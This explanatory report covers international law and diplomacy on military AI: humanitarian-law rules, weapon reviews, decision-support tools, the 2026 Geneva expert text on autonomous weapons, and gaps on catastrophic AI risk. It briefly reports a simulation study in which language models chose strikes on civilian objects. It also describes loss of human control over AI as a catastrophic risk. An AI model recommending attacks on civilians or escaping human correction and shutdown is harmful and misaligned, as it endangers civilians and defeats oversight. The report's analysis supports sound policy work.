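# Minimum international norms for AI in armed conflict and for catastrophic AI risk

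## Existing law and the meaning of a minimum norm

A minimum international norm is a standard of conduct that no party should fall below. Governments, humanitarian organisations, scientists and companies have proposed such norms for artificial intelligence (AI) in two fields. One is armed conflict, where armed forces use AI in weapons, in software that helps commanders choose targets, and in cyber operations, logistics and surveillance. The other is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. States have been writing law for the conduct of war since the 1860s but have written very little for catastrophic AI risk.

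A minimum norm may require less than good practice does. An army that trains its drone crews for six weeks may satisfy the same norm as one that trains them for a year. A minimum norm may be binding or voluntary. A binding norm creates a legal obligation, which may come from a treaty or from customary international law. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Customary law is practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law, and it also binds states that never joined a treaty on the subject, so it comes closer to a true minimum than most treaties do. A voluntary norm is a political promise that a state can break without violating the law, though it may lose trust.

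Proposals also differ in how they draw the limit. A red line forbids an AI behaviour, capability or use outright. An example is a rule that no weapon may select human targets by itself. A threshold is a stated level of risk, capability or computing power at which a duty or prohibition begins, such as a size above which anyone who trains a model must test it for dangerous abilities.

Limits also differ in what they apply to. A rule on use restricts what people do with something they may lawfully have, while a rule on capability restricts what they may build or possess. States have applied both kinds of rule to anti-personnel landmines. They first restricted how armies could use the mines, and many states later banned them altogether.

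### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, covers AI without mentioning it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that has helped to develop much of this law. Its *Artificial intelligence in military domain* states that IHL applies to all means and methods of warfare, including AI. The main written source for the rules on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Three of its rules matter most here, and an imaginary strike shows how they work.

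A commander has a drone with a small guided bomb. A lookout reports that enemy fighters are loading mortar shells onto a white flatbed truck outside a bakery. Farmers in the district drive the same model of truck.

The first rule, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The truck is a military objective by its use because it is carrying shells. If the fighters unload it and return it to a farmer, it becomes a civilian object again, though its shape has not changed. The bakery is a civilian object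 throughout. A commander who did not know which truck held the shells, and bombed the whole street to be sure of hitting it, would be making an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits.

The law allows some civilian deaths, but the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a commander expects that destroying a truckload of mortar shells would kill six people queuing for bread. The rule gives no figure for how many deaths would be excessive, and the law judges the commander's decision by what could be expected beforehand, not by how many people die. Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* describes the rule as an "absolute ceiling" on expected civilian harm, but the height of that ceiling depends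 on the target, and two honest officers may disagree about it.

Article 57 sets out the duty to take precautions. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Here that might mean using a smaller charge or waiting until the truck reaches open road. If another target offers a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, the commander must choose that one. Attackers must give effective advance warning where an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive, which presupposes that someone can notice the change and still stop the bomb.

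Not every military power has joined the Protocol. A United Nations list of parties as of 14 June 2024 includes China, Russia, Ukraine, France and the United Kingdom. The United States and Israel appear on it only as parties to a later protocol about an additional protective emblem, and India, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye do not appear. The basic rules still bind states outside the Protocol, because much of it restates customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, concluded from state practice that proportionality is a customary rule in both international and non-international armed conflicts. The prohibition on excessive civilian harm is therefore about as close to a universal minimum as the law of war gets. The duty to review new weapons in advance is less firmly established.

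### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol creates that duty. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon prohibited in all circumstances should never reach the battlefield, and reviewers attach conditions to one prohibited only in some. The duty applies in peacetime, years before anyone plans a strike. It is the closest these rules come to controlling capability, although reviewers still assess how the weapon would be used.

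Many parties to the Protocol apparently neglect their duty to review weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews, though more than 170 are parties. The estimate is old, and states usually keep their reviews secret, so the real number could be higher. The United States and Israel review their weapons even though they are not parties. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

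This gap could arguably be closed without a new treaty. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, and the ICRC reads a duty of legal review into that obligation. Buchan agrees only in part. He reads the obligation as requiring a state to check a weapon against IHL before fielding it, whereas Article 36 requires review from the study and development stage, against every rule of international law that binds the state.

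AI makes the review harder. Tests may show that a system distinguishes fighters from civilians very reliably even though nobody can explain how it does so. Buchan warns that compliance may then be "more luck than judgement". Developers may have trained the system on poor or unrepresentative data. An enemy may alter the look of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. A system that goes on learning after deployment may no longer behave like the one the reviewers approved. Australia reviews autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, but this leaves unclear when gradual change through learning becomes material. Reviewers who have doubts can approve a system only for defence, for stable surroundings or for use under constant human control, and they can reject it if none of these restrictions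 is adequate.

### One strike, three kinds of system

The commander's drone can carry out the same attack with very different amounts of human involvement.

If the drone is remotely operated, a pilot watches the truck through a camera and releases the bomb. The pilot may be a thousand kilometres away, but a person has chosen this truck, at this moment, with the queue in view. The Turkish news outlet Anews notes in an explainer that such a drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its operator. A drone operated this way raises no new question about who applies the law.

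A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. Here it might combine satellite images, phone signals and the lookout's report, and mark the white truck as a probable ammunition carrier. *Deciding under algorithms* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes such tools as fully integrated into today's conflicts. Buchan, drawing largely on press reports, gives two Israeli examples from the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, and Gospel proposes buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the suggestions and officers make the final decisions.

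The law therefore still leaves the decision to a person, but that person may not really make it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and warns that an officer under pressure may become a "human rubber stamp". It also acknowledges that careful use of AI could reduce civilian harm, for instance by detecting civilians near a target or helping to select a less destructive weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as states accept statistical outputs in place of legal assessment. That would lower the minimum in practice even if the law stayed the same.

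One experiment suggests what the software might recommend. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models chose military actions. All three targeted civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These figures are a poor guide to any system in service today, because newer models have long since replaced these and the simulations had no officer to overrule the models' decisions. The difference between the models is more informative, since an army that picks one model over another may also be picking a different level of danger for civilians.

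It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers this kind of software. Buchan argues that it does when the software informs targeting, because the software then directly affects a force's offensive capability. The ICRC likewise says states should review decision-making systems that affect how armed forces use weapons. But the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so it may never review a separate targeting tool.

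An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention (the next section covers the wording that UN experts have agreed). For example, the commander might launch a drone to circle over the town with a target profile, which is a stored description of what to attack, such as a flatbed truck of a certain shape with a warm engine. The drone would strike anything that matched, so the commander would have chosen a type of object, an area and a period of time, but not the particular truck. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. An ordinary landmine qualifies under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

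The ICRC concludes from the existing rules that users must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could carry out, across the whole area and period, would be lawful, because they cannot know exactly what it will hit or when. No commander could do that over this town. The profile fits the farmers' trucks as well as the fighters', the shells that distinguish them may be under a tarpaulin, and the queue at the bakery changes by the minute. The same method might well be lawful against warships on an empty stretch of sea, which is closer to present practice. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene.

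Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. An officer who approves each of a decision-support system's recommendations after a few seconds may exercise less judgement than one who spends an hour deciding where to release an autonomous weapon and how long to let it operate. Much of the argument in later cases is therefore about how much judgement and control people must keep over a weapon's use and effects.

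### Why catastrophic risk has no comparable law

Proposals about catastrophic AI risk usually address three harms. An AI model might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, for example by guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen. It might carry out, or help people carry out, cyberattacks large enough to disable power grids or hospitals. People might also lose control of AI systems, meaning they could no longer correct them or shut them down.

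Existing law covers parts of this. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and the ICRC counts AI-enabled versions of both among the law's existing red lines. But those treaties do not specify how much help with such weapons a general-purpose model must be able to give before its developer has to test or withhold it. In wartime, IHL limits cyber operations that amount to attacks, though not all states extend that term to operations that disable computer systems or delete data without physical damage. In peacetime, criminal law can punish the attacker, but that does little once an attack has shut down hospitals. Existing law is least suited to loss of control. The ICRC holds that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, and a system that has escaped human control has no user whose compliance could prevent the harm.

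The law of war also had foundations that rules on catastrophic AI risk lack. It grew out of centuries of fighting, and it applies to a recognisable act, the attack, by identifiable parties. An AI catastrophe could begin with a private company training a model in peacetime for mostly harmless purposes. A rule that applied only after the harmful act would come too late, so it would have to restrict capability, and governments have no settled practice of doing that for general-purpose software. They also haven't agreed on what counts as a catastrophe, though some proposals set a numerical threshold. Governments could set up an equivalent of the Article 36 review now, but its reviewers would have no body of international rules to check a model against. Regional law fills a little of this gap. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose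 models, but only for models on the EU market.

States can agree on limits before a disaster happens. The ICRC points out that they banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding laser weapons in the 1990s before either was in wide use. But those were single devices with a narrow military purpose, and a state could give them up without losing much. Few governments think of advanced AI that way. When the United States voted against a 2025 UN resolution on military AI, it objected to "a global governance regime" over a critical technology, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Better drafting would not resolve that objection, because it is to international control itself.

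Views differ on whether existing law is already the minimum or needs additions. One view is that IHL binds the parties to a conflict whatever technology they use, so states should apply the rules they have and leave other dangers to national law. The other is that general rules leave too much undecided when no person chooses the target, and barely address catastrophic risk, so states must agree on specific limits for both.

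## The 2026 expert text on autonomous weapons

On the night of 4–5 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva adopted a text that describes autonomous weapons, restates the law on their use and lists ways for people to keep that use lawful. States have discussed these weapons in the group since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Whatever the group adopts must therefore be acceptable to the United States, Russia, China and India as well as to states that want strict new rules.

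The text creates no legal obligations. The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which states could later use in a treaty or a political declaration. How far the text amounts to a minimum norm depends on what the agreed wording requires and whether the states that accepted it interpret it the same way.

Sources differ on the date of adoption. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gives it as Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch places it in the early hours of 5 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair "stopped the clock" on Friday evening with work still to do. This diplomatic custom lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing its official date.

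### From eleven principles to a rolling text

CCW parties agreed in 2013 to hold expert talks on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the GGE agreed on 11 guiding principles. Among other things, they affirmed that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. They did not define an autonomous weapon or specify how much control people must keep, which left room for very different doctrines. The US Department of Defense's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), for instance, treats as lawful some weapons that select targets their operators did not specifically intend to hit. One example is an active protection system that reliably directs its force at the incoming projectiles it is meant to shoot down.

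The group's 2023 report concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). CCW parties then gave the group three years to write the elements of an instrument. Mr in den Bosch gathered states' proposals into a single draft and revised it after each round of talks, so delegates called it the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from November 2024 and several revisions during 2025.

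The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, 2025; LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems) contains wording on which states had reached provisional consensus, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. A revision of 5 June 2026 became the draft final report. When the last session opened on 31 August, Brazil, speaking for 39 parties, and Algeria, speaking for the African Group, both called that draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The UN makes these transcripts with speech-recognition software and does not treat them as official records, but they include the reasons states gave for their positions. By the end of the week, several provisions had been removed from the draft. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

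### Which weapons the text covers

The group calls its description of autonomous weapons a "working characterization" because states may still change it. The December draft described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The September text replaces "can" with "is capable of" and adds an exception for targets that people have already determined.

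The text covers, for example, a drone that a brigade launches over a valley to destroy any tank of a certain class that it finds in the next two hours. Officers set these limits, but the drone selects which tank to attack. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the adoption that the group understood the paragraph this way: a system remains within the characterisation if people specify only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack.

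Now suppose that scouts have followed six tanks along a river road, and the brigade sends a drone to attack those six. The officers have identified a particular formation, which was the chair's example of a "specific group of targets", so the exception applies and the text does not cover the attack, even if the drone's software selects which of the six to hit. Three days earlier, Norway had described almost the same case, a convoy of enemy tanks on a certain road that nobody had singled out individually, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Norway also thought that an operator who names three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would still be using an autonomous weapon, since the three do not form a group in space and time. The chair's statement did not settle that case.

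Some states wanted people to choose every target. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred the phrase "group of specific targets" to the chair's wording, which deliberately put "specific" before "group". Bangladesh explained that the phrase it preferred would require a person to determine each member of the group.

The phrase "is capable of" matters because most weapons have more than one mode. A manufacturer might sell a drone that a pilot normally flies, with a search mode for when jamming cuts the radio link. If the characterisation depended on a weapon's purpose or main function, the manufacturer could argue that this was a piloted drone. During the final week, the chair suggested wording about components that operate together "to identify, select and engage" a target. Israel and Greece preferred that version, while the United Kingdom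 led a campaign to restore "can". The chair's final explanation favoured the British position. He said that a system's capability decides the matter, and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function.

If the brigade sends this two-mode drone at the six tanks on the river road, the drone's capability places it within the characterisation, but the way the brigade is using it points to the exception. The chair asked states to read the sentences "together and consistently", but that does not settle which one prevails.

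The focus on capability also helped with a long dispute over the word "lethal". South Korea, Israel and Greece wanted the text to refer to engaging a target "with lethal force". Belgium objected that this could exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Denmark pointed out that IHL has no test of lethality. The group kept a paragraph under which a weapon is still covered when a particular use kills nobody, such as a strike that only destroys a radar.

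Brazil and Ireland saw a loophole in the exception for predetermined targets. An operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the further it travels. The six tanks may have reached a village by the time the drone arrives. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. China replied that since the First World War armies have used weapons that the target sets off, so the operator cannot know in advance exactly when they will go off. A condition about timing would bring many of these older, non-autonomous weapons within the text. Israel argued that a person makes the critical judgement when choosing the target. The chair did not mention timing in his recorded understanding.

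Some weapons already in service fit the characterisation. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), written before the final session, describes the Israeli-made Harpy, which can circle an area without anyone knowing where a target is, compare radar signals with a stored library and dive on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Weapons like this can be lawful. The characterisation determines only which weapons the rest of the text applies to.

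### Existing law and the prohibitions

The general provisions of the December draft mostly restate existing law, including that IHL governs every weapon and binds states and people, not machines. Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the public conscience. On 3 September the chair removed a phrase about the law applying regardless of technology, because some rules concern only particular weapons, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

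States argued more about which law should govern the use of these weapons. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL". Türkiye and Russia wanted IHL alone. Portugal, Chile and Brazil wanted the broader phrase, partly because human rights law also matters in armed conflict and because police forces might one day use such weapons. The United States feared that the broader phrase would suggest that human control was already a legal duty under some other branch of law. It proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase that CCW parties had already accepted in the treaty's preamble. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair used nearly the same words when presenting the result the following week. Human Rights Watch, however, says the text was narrowed from all international law to IHL alone. On either account, the text does little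 to address the use of autonomous weapons in peacetime, such as at a border post.

The prohibitions are the first tier of what delegates call the two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others. The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. It also prohibited attacks on civilians. The same rules would apply to weapons that are not autonomous, such as rifles.

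One prohibition is better suited to the technology. It forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. If the brigade's engineers don't know whether the drone will mistake a combine harvester for a tank, the brigade must not launch it in the valley at harvest time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls this provision essential because it puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. It also asks for stricter prohibitions, chiefly on autonomous weapons that target people, but the group did not adopt them.

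### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

Many states had originally wanted the phrase "meaningful human control". The December draft instead required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and on 1 September Sweden reminded the group that this wording was already a compromise. According to that day's United Nations transcript, the United States objected that the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and that neither control nor judgement was a legal standard. It wanted the text to explain what "context-appropriate" meant. In August the chair had suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer came before "control".

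The new order reflects a disagreement about machines. The United States argued that armed forces have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these controls carry out judgements people made earlier. A timer that switches a drone off after two hours would be a simple example. Britain took a similar position, that people exercise judgement and states put measures of control over their systems. Egypt replied that judgement must come first, because otherwise a weapon could pass because of its technical controls, with the human decision treated as an afterthought. Portugal worried that the new order would permit control without any person involved.

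By this stage hardly anyone was asking for constant supervision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, accepted that control need not be constant or direct. States disagreed about whether a decision before launch was enough. Czechia thought that people could exercise judgement during legal review and testing, and by setting targets, areas and time limits before deployment. Ireland proposed that people must also keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation", so that one decision before launch could not substitute for human judgement indefinitely. Germany liked most of the Irish wording but wanted to cut "throughout the operation" because it might imply constant oversight. Austria refused any wording that would make a single advance authorisation sufficient.

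Sari explains why this dispute is hard to settle. The duty to verify a target applies to the particular object the weapon will strike. When the brigade launches its drone over the valley, officers can confirm that tanks of this class are lawful targets, but they cannot confirm that a shape under the trees is such a tank, because the drone has not found it yet. Sari concludes that the machine must do part of the verification. He reads the ICRC as requiring people to make every legal determination before launch, and he objects that this would make every weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw. Commanders could have the drone check with a person before it fires, rely on the drone's own assessment, or program it to break off when it meets a legal question it cannot handle. Checking with a person slows the attack, and breaking off means giving up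 many strikes. Relying on the drone's assessment requires more than current systems can do when they must weigh civilian harm. Ireland's proposal would have ruled out some versions of this last option, but an army that expects jamming has good reason to want it kept open.

The group agreed that control and human judgement are needed to uphold compliance with the law. The United States praised this part of the report at the preparatory meeting the following week, and Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance. Both governments have opposed new binding rules on these weapons, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, so their acceptance supports treating this sentence as a minimum norm more strongly than the backing of states that already wanted a treaty.

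### The limits, one by one

A general requirement of control gives a commander little guidance unless the limits are specified. The GGE on LAWS specified them in the December draft but gave no figures.

**Target types.** Commanders were to limit the kinds of target a weapon could attack, so the brigade could restrict its drone to one class of tank. The draft would also have restricted use to "military objects", which the ICRC understood to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These are much less likely than a bus or truck borrowed by the military to be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The restriction to military objects was gone by July.

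**Duration.** Officers can predict fairly well who will be in the valley over two hours, but not over two days. Ireland made the general point that the gap between the human decision and the use of force widens as the operation goes on. The draft left the length of the operation to the user.

**Area.** The December draft mentioned geographical scope and called for a "defined perimeter". The reference to a perimeter had been removed by the final session, which Stop Killer Robots regretted, but the wording that states debated on 1 September still included geographical scope. India wanted to replace "restricting" with the more neutral "adjusting".

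**Number of engagements.** The brigade might allow its drone to attack twice and then return. In August the chair suggested deleting this limit because the text already restricted the scale of an operation. Czechia agreed because a defensive system facing many incoming threats may need to fire many times within seconds. Türkiye thought a fixed number would not work when several platforms operate together, and Italy feared that a cap would only lead armies to field more systems. Egypt wanted to keep the limit because it was one of the few in the text that anyone could count and verify. Stop Killer Robots argued that a weapon with no limit on its attacks seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. The Czech example is a good argument against setting one number for all weapons, but the text could still require states to set a number suited to each mission.

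**Deactivation.** States were to make sure that people could switch a weapon off in time, or that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Spain and Italy wanted to keep this requirement. India replied that timely deactivation is a matter of design and not always possible, and that operators might instead redirect a weapon to another target. The United States doubted that the law always requires such a mechanism.

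**Changes by machine learning.** Under the December draft, a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". For example, a drone sent to find tanks could not decide by itself to hunt for trucks if it found none. Türkiye objected that a drone that has lost its link under electronic attack needs some freedom to defend itself and finish its task. It suggested that a person could authorise the later use of the modified system instead of each modification. Germany thought a person should execute or authorise any substantial change, whenever it happened. The provision was probably cut or greatly weakened in the final hours. Türkiye was still referring to a paragraph on mission parameters on the last evening, but the following week France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission among the elements missing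 from the report, according to the United Nations transcript.

States also disagreed about whether they had to apply all these limits or could choose among them. South Korea, India, Czechia and France treated them as examples whose use depends on the situation. Ireland wanted them to be mandatory, because without them the text would only restate IHL. States still describe the outcome differently. Italy praised measures that translate human judgement and control into practice, while Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply them. The United States referred to measures that "can support" compliance, which suggests that it sees them as optional.

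### Review, testing and accountability

The December draft also covered the periods before and after a weapon's use. States were to conduct legal reviews, and to review later modifications that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets. They were also to test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, and reduce data bias and automation bias. Mexico defended realistic testing in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), arguing that tests must reproduce the unpredictability of real combat.

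The chair softened one requirement on 3 September. States would no longer have to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects, only that these "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to guarantee. The United Nations transcript contains no test for whether something can be understood. A manual that correctly explains how a drone behaves might satisfy the new wording even if the officer on duty has never read it.

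The review of modified weapons appears to have been dropped from the text, since France listed it among the missing elements. The United States also named it among the subjects on which the group had needed more time. The text therefore does not settle when a system that keeps learning needs a new Article 36 review. France also said that technical detail on testing was missing.

Under the December draft, states, parties to conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons. The draft required states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of command, suppress violations and maintain internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. In September the chair reworded two of the later paragraphs to reflect states' different obligations, and shortened one of them to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. The adopted text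 still contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but France listed their practical implementation as unfinished work. If the drone in the valley destroyed a harvester, the principle that people are answerable would clearly apply, but who must investigate, and how, would remain largely a national matter.

### What the last revisions removed

Most of the cuts came from the December draft, but one removed wording that had entered the text only in 2026.

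| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Paragraph absent; the chair withdrew it on 3 September (United Nations) |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development absent (Human Rights Watch) |
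| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them within the chain of command | Absent (Human Rights Watch) |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not listed; added by June 2026 | Absent (Human Rights Watch) |

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" would have turned existing obligations into recommendations. He suggested that states might return to the paragraph in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk that such weapons end up in the wrong hands. The removal is a considerable loss for a minimum norm because this provision most clearly restricted what states may possess, while the remaining prohibitions concern what they do with a weapon once they have it.

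The four technical qualities in the June draft applied to a weapon's critical functions. Sari, who quotes them, explains that a commander may hand a task to a machine only if someone can anticipate how it will perform and account afterwards for what it did. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL and had no shared meaning. The chair tried adding explanations on 3 September, but the terms were dropped within two days. The US Department of Defense had itself made at least one of the qualities, sufficient reliability, a condition of lawful use in 2020. The dispute may have been over writing these qualities into a general requirement, since few would deny that they matter.

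It is harder to say who removed the references to ethics and to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, but does not say which government was responsible for each cut. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute. Ethical considerations had support beyond the states that wanted a treaty, including from India. The United States had asked that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law, and a reference to ethics would not easily meet that standard. On development, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industrial activity or require states to share source code or training data.

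### The same words, read differently

Türkiye joined the consensus but explained in the same statement that it thought it was accepting little. Its understandings, recorded in the United Nations transcript of the last formal session, show how states that disagree can accept the same text.

Several paragraphs state what governments "must" do. Türkiye reads "must" as a reminder of obligations that each state already has, not as evidence that those obligations bind every state. In the paragraph on legal review, for example, "must" repeats the Article 36 duty for parties to Additional Protocol I, such as Austria. Türkiye is not a party, and it stated that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. On that reading, the paragraph may require nothing of Türkiye that it was not already doing.

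Türkiye and Austria also differ on control. Türkiye holds that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Austria does not ask for constant direct control either, but it wants people to reassess as circumstances change, while Türkiye accepts autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. If a school bus enters the valley an hour after launch, someone should be able to notice and act under the Austrian approach, while under the Turkish approach the limits set before launch might be enough, provided the attack still complied with IHL. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty or the basis for one.

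Austria and Switzerland drew the opposite conclusion from the same consensus. On 3 September Switzerland described the draft as already "a minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Austria also called it a minimum. After further changes, at the United Nations meeting a week later, Austria said the text was well below its expectations, and Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central. Both still wanted to use the text as the starting point for a legally binding instrument. The group passed it to the CCW's Review Conference in November.

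Russia welcomed the report at the same meeting but saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons could have advantages under IHL, and that states should decide for themselves which "forms and methods" of human control to use. One army could then require an officer to approve each strike while another relied on time and area limits set before launch, and both could claim to meet the norm. Austria and Switzerland treat the September text as a minimum to build on, but if Russia's reading prevails, each government will decide for itself what that minimum is.

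## The November 2026 decision on treaty negotiations

The experts' text went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Many of the convention's parties wanted the conference to launch negotiations on a treaty that would go further than the experts' text. The ICRC had already drafted some of the rules it wanted in such a treaty.

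### The rules the ICRC wanted

Most supporters of a treaty favour the two-tier approach of prohibitions and restrictions. The prohibitions in the September text largely repeat existing law. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes new bans on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those that are unpredictable. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

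According to the ICRC working paper of August 2026, the first ban would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons with a target profile that represents a person. The wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Because the ban covers development, it would restrict capability as well as use.

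Suppose the brigade from the previous section sets its drone to target anyone carrying a rifle. If a soldier sees the drone, drops the rifle and raises both hands, the law protects the soldier from that moment. It also protects a wounded soldier who can no longer fight but still has a rifle slung across the chest, and a shepherd with a hunting gun was never a lawful target. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

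Armies would lose a lot under this ban, because soldiers on foot are often the main target. An army that lost its radio links to jamming could still send an autonomous drone after tanks, but not after the infantry advancing beside them. (The ban would not protect the tank crews, since the profile would represent a vehicle.) A state short of soldiers might also want guns that can guard a position by themselves. And if a machine one day recognised surrender more reliably than a tired conscript, the ban would still forbid its use. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, rejects that last argument in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). She objects to an algorithm determining who lives and dies, which is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Because this objection is moral, better test results would not end the dispute.

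The case for banning unpredictable weapons is closer to existing law, because a commander cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage without some idea of what the weapon will do. The December draft prohibited weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, but negotiators dropped the prohibition in the last week of talks. Brazil and the ICRC said they regretted its loss a few days later at the preparatory committee for the Review Conference, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The practical objection is that no weapon is perfectly predictable. Artillery shells scatter, for example, so a treaty would need a test of how much uncertainty is too much. Without one, each army would decide whether its own weapons were predictable enough.

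For the second tier, the ICRC wants to restore the restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which are unlikely to be in civilian use when the weapon strikes. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons mostly against such objects, so the rule would restrict them little today. It would restrict them more in a war against a militia that fights from pickup trucks. A pickup with a machine gun bolted to the back is a lawful target because of how it is used, but it is not military by nature, so an army could not use autonomous weapons against it.

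The proposed limits on area and duration contain no figures. They would keep the operation small enough for the commander's assessment at launch to remain valid. The armed forces object mainly to rigid limits, because a maximum suited to a town would be far too restrictive over empty sea. The ICRC's approach allows for this difference, but it also lets a commander set generous limits.

### The consensus rule

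Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block a proposal that the other 127 support. It can do this without arguing against the proposal itself, by objecting to the agenda, the list of speakers or a paragraph on another subject until the week of meetings ends.

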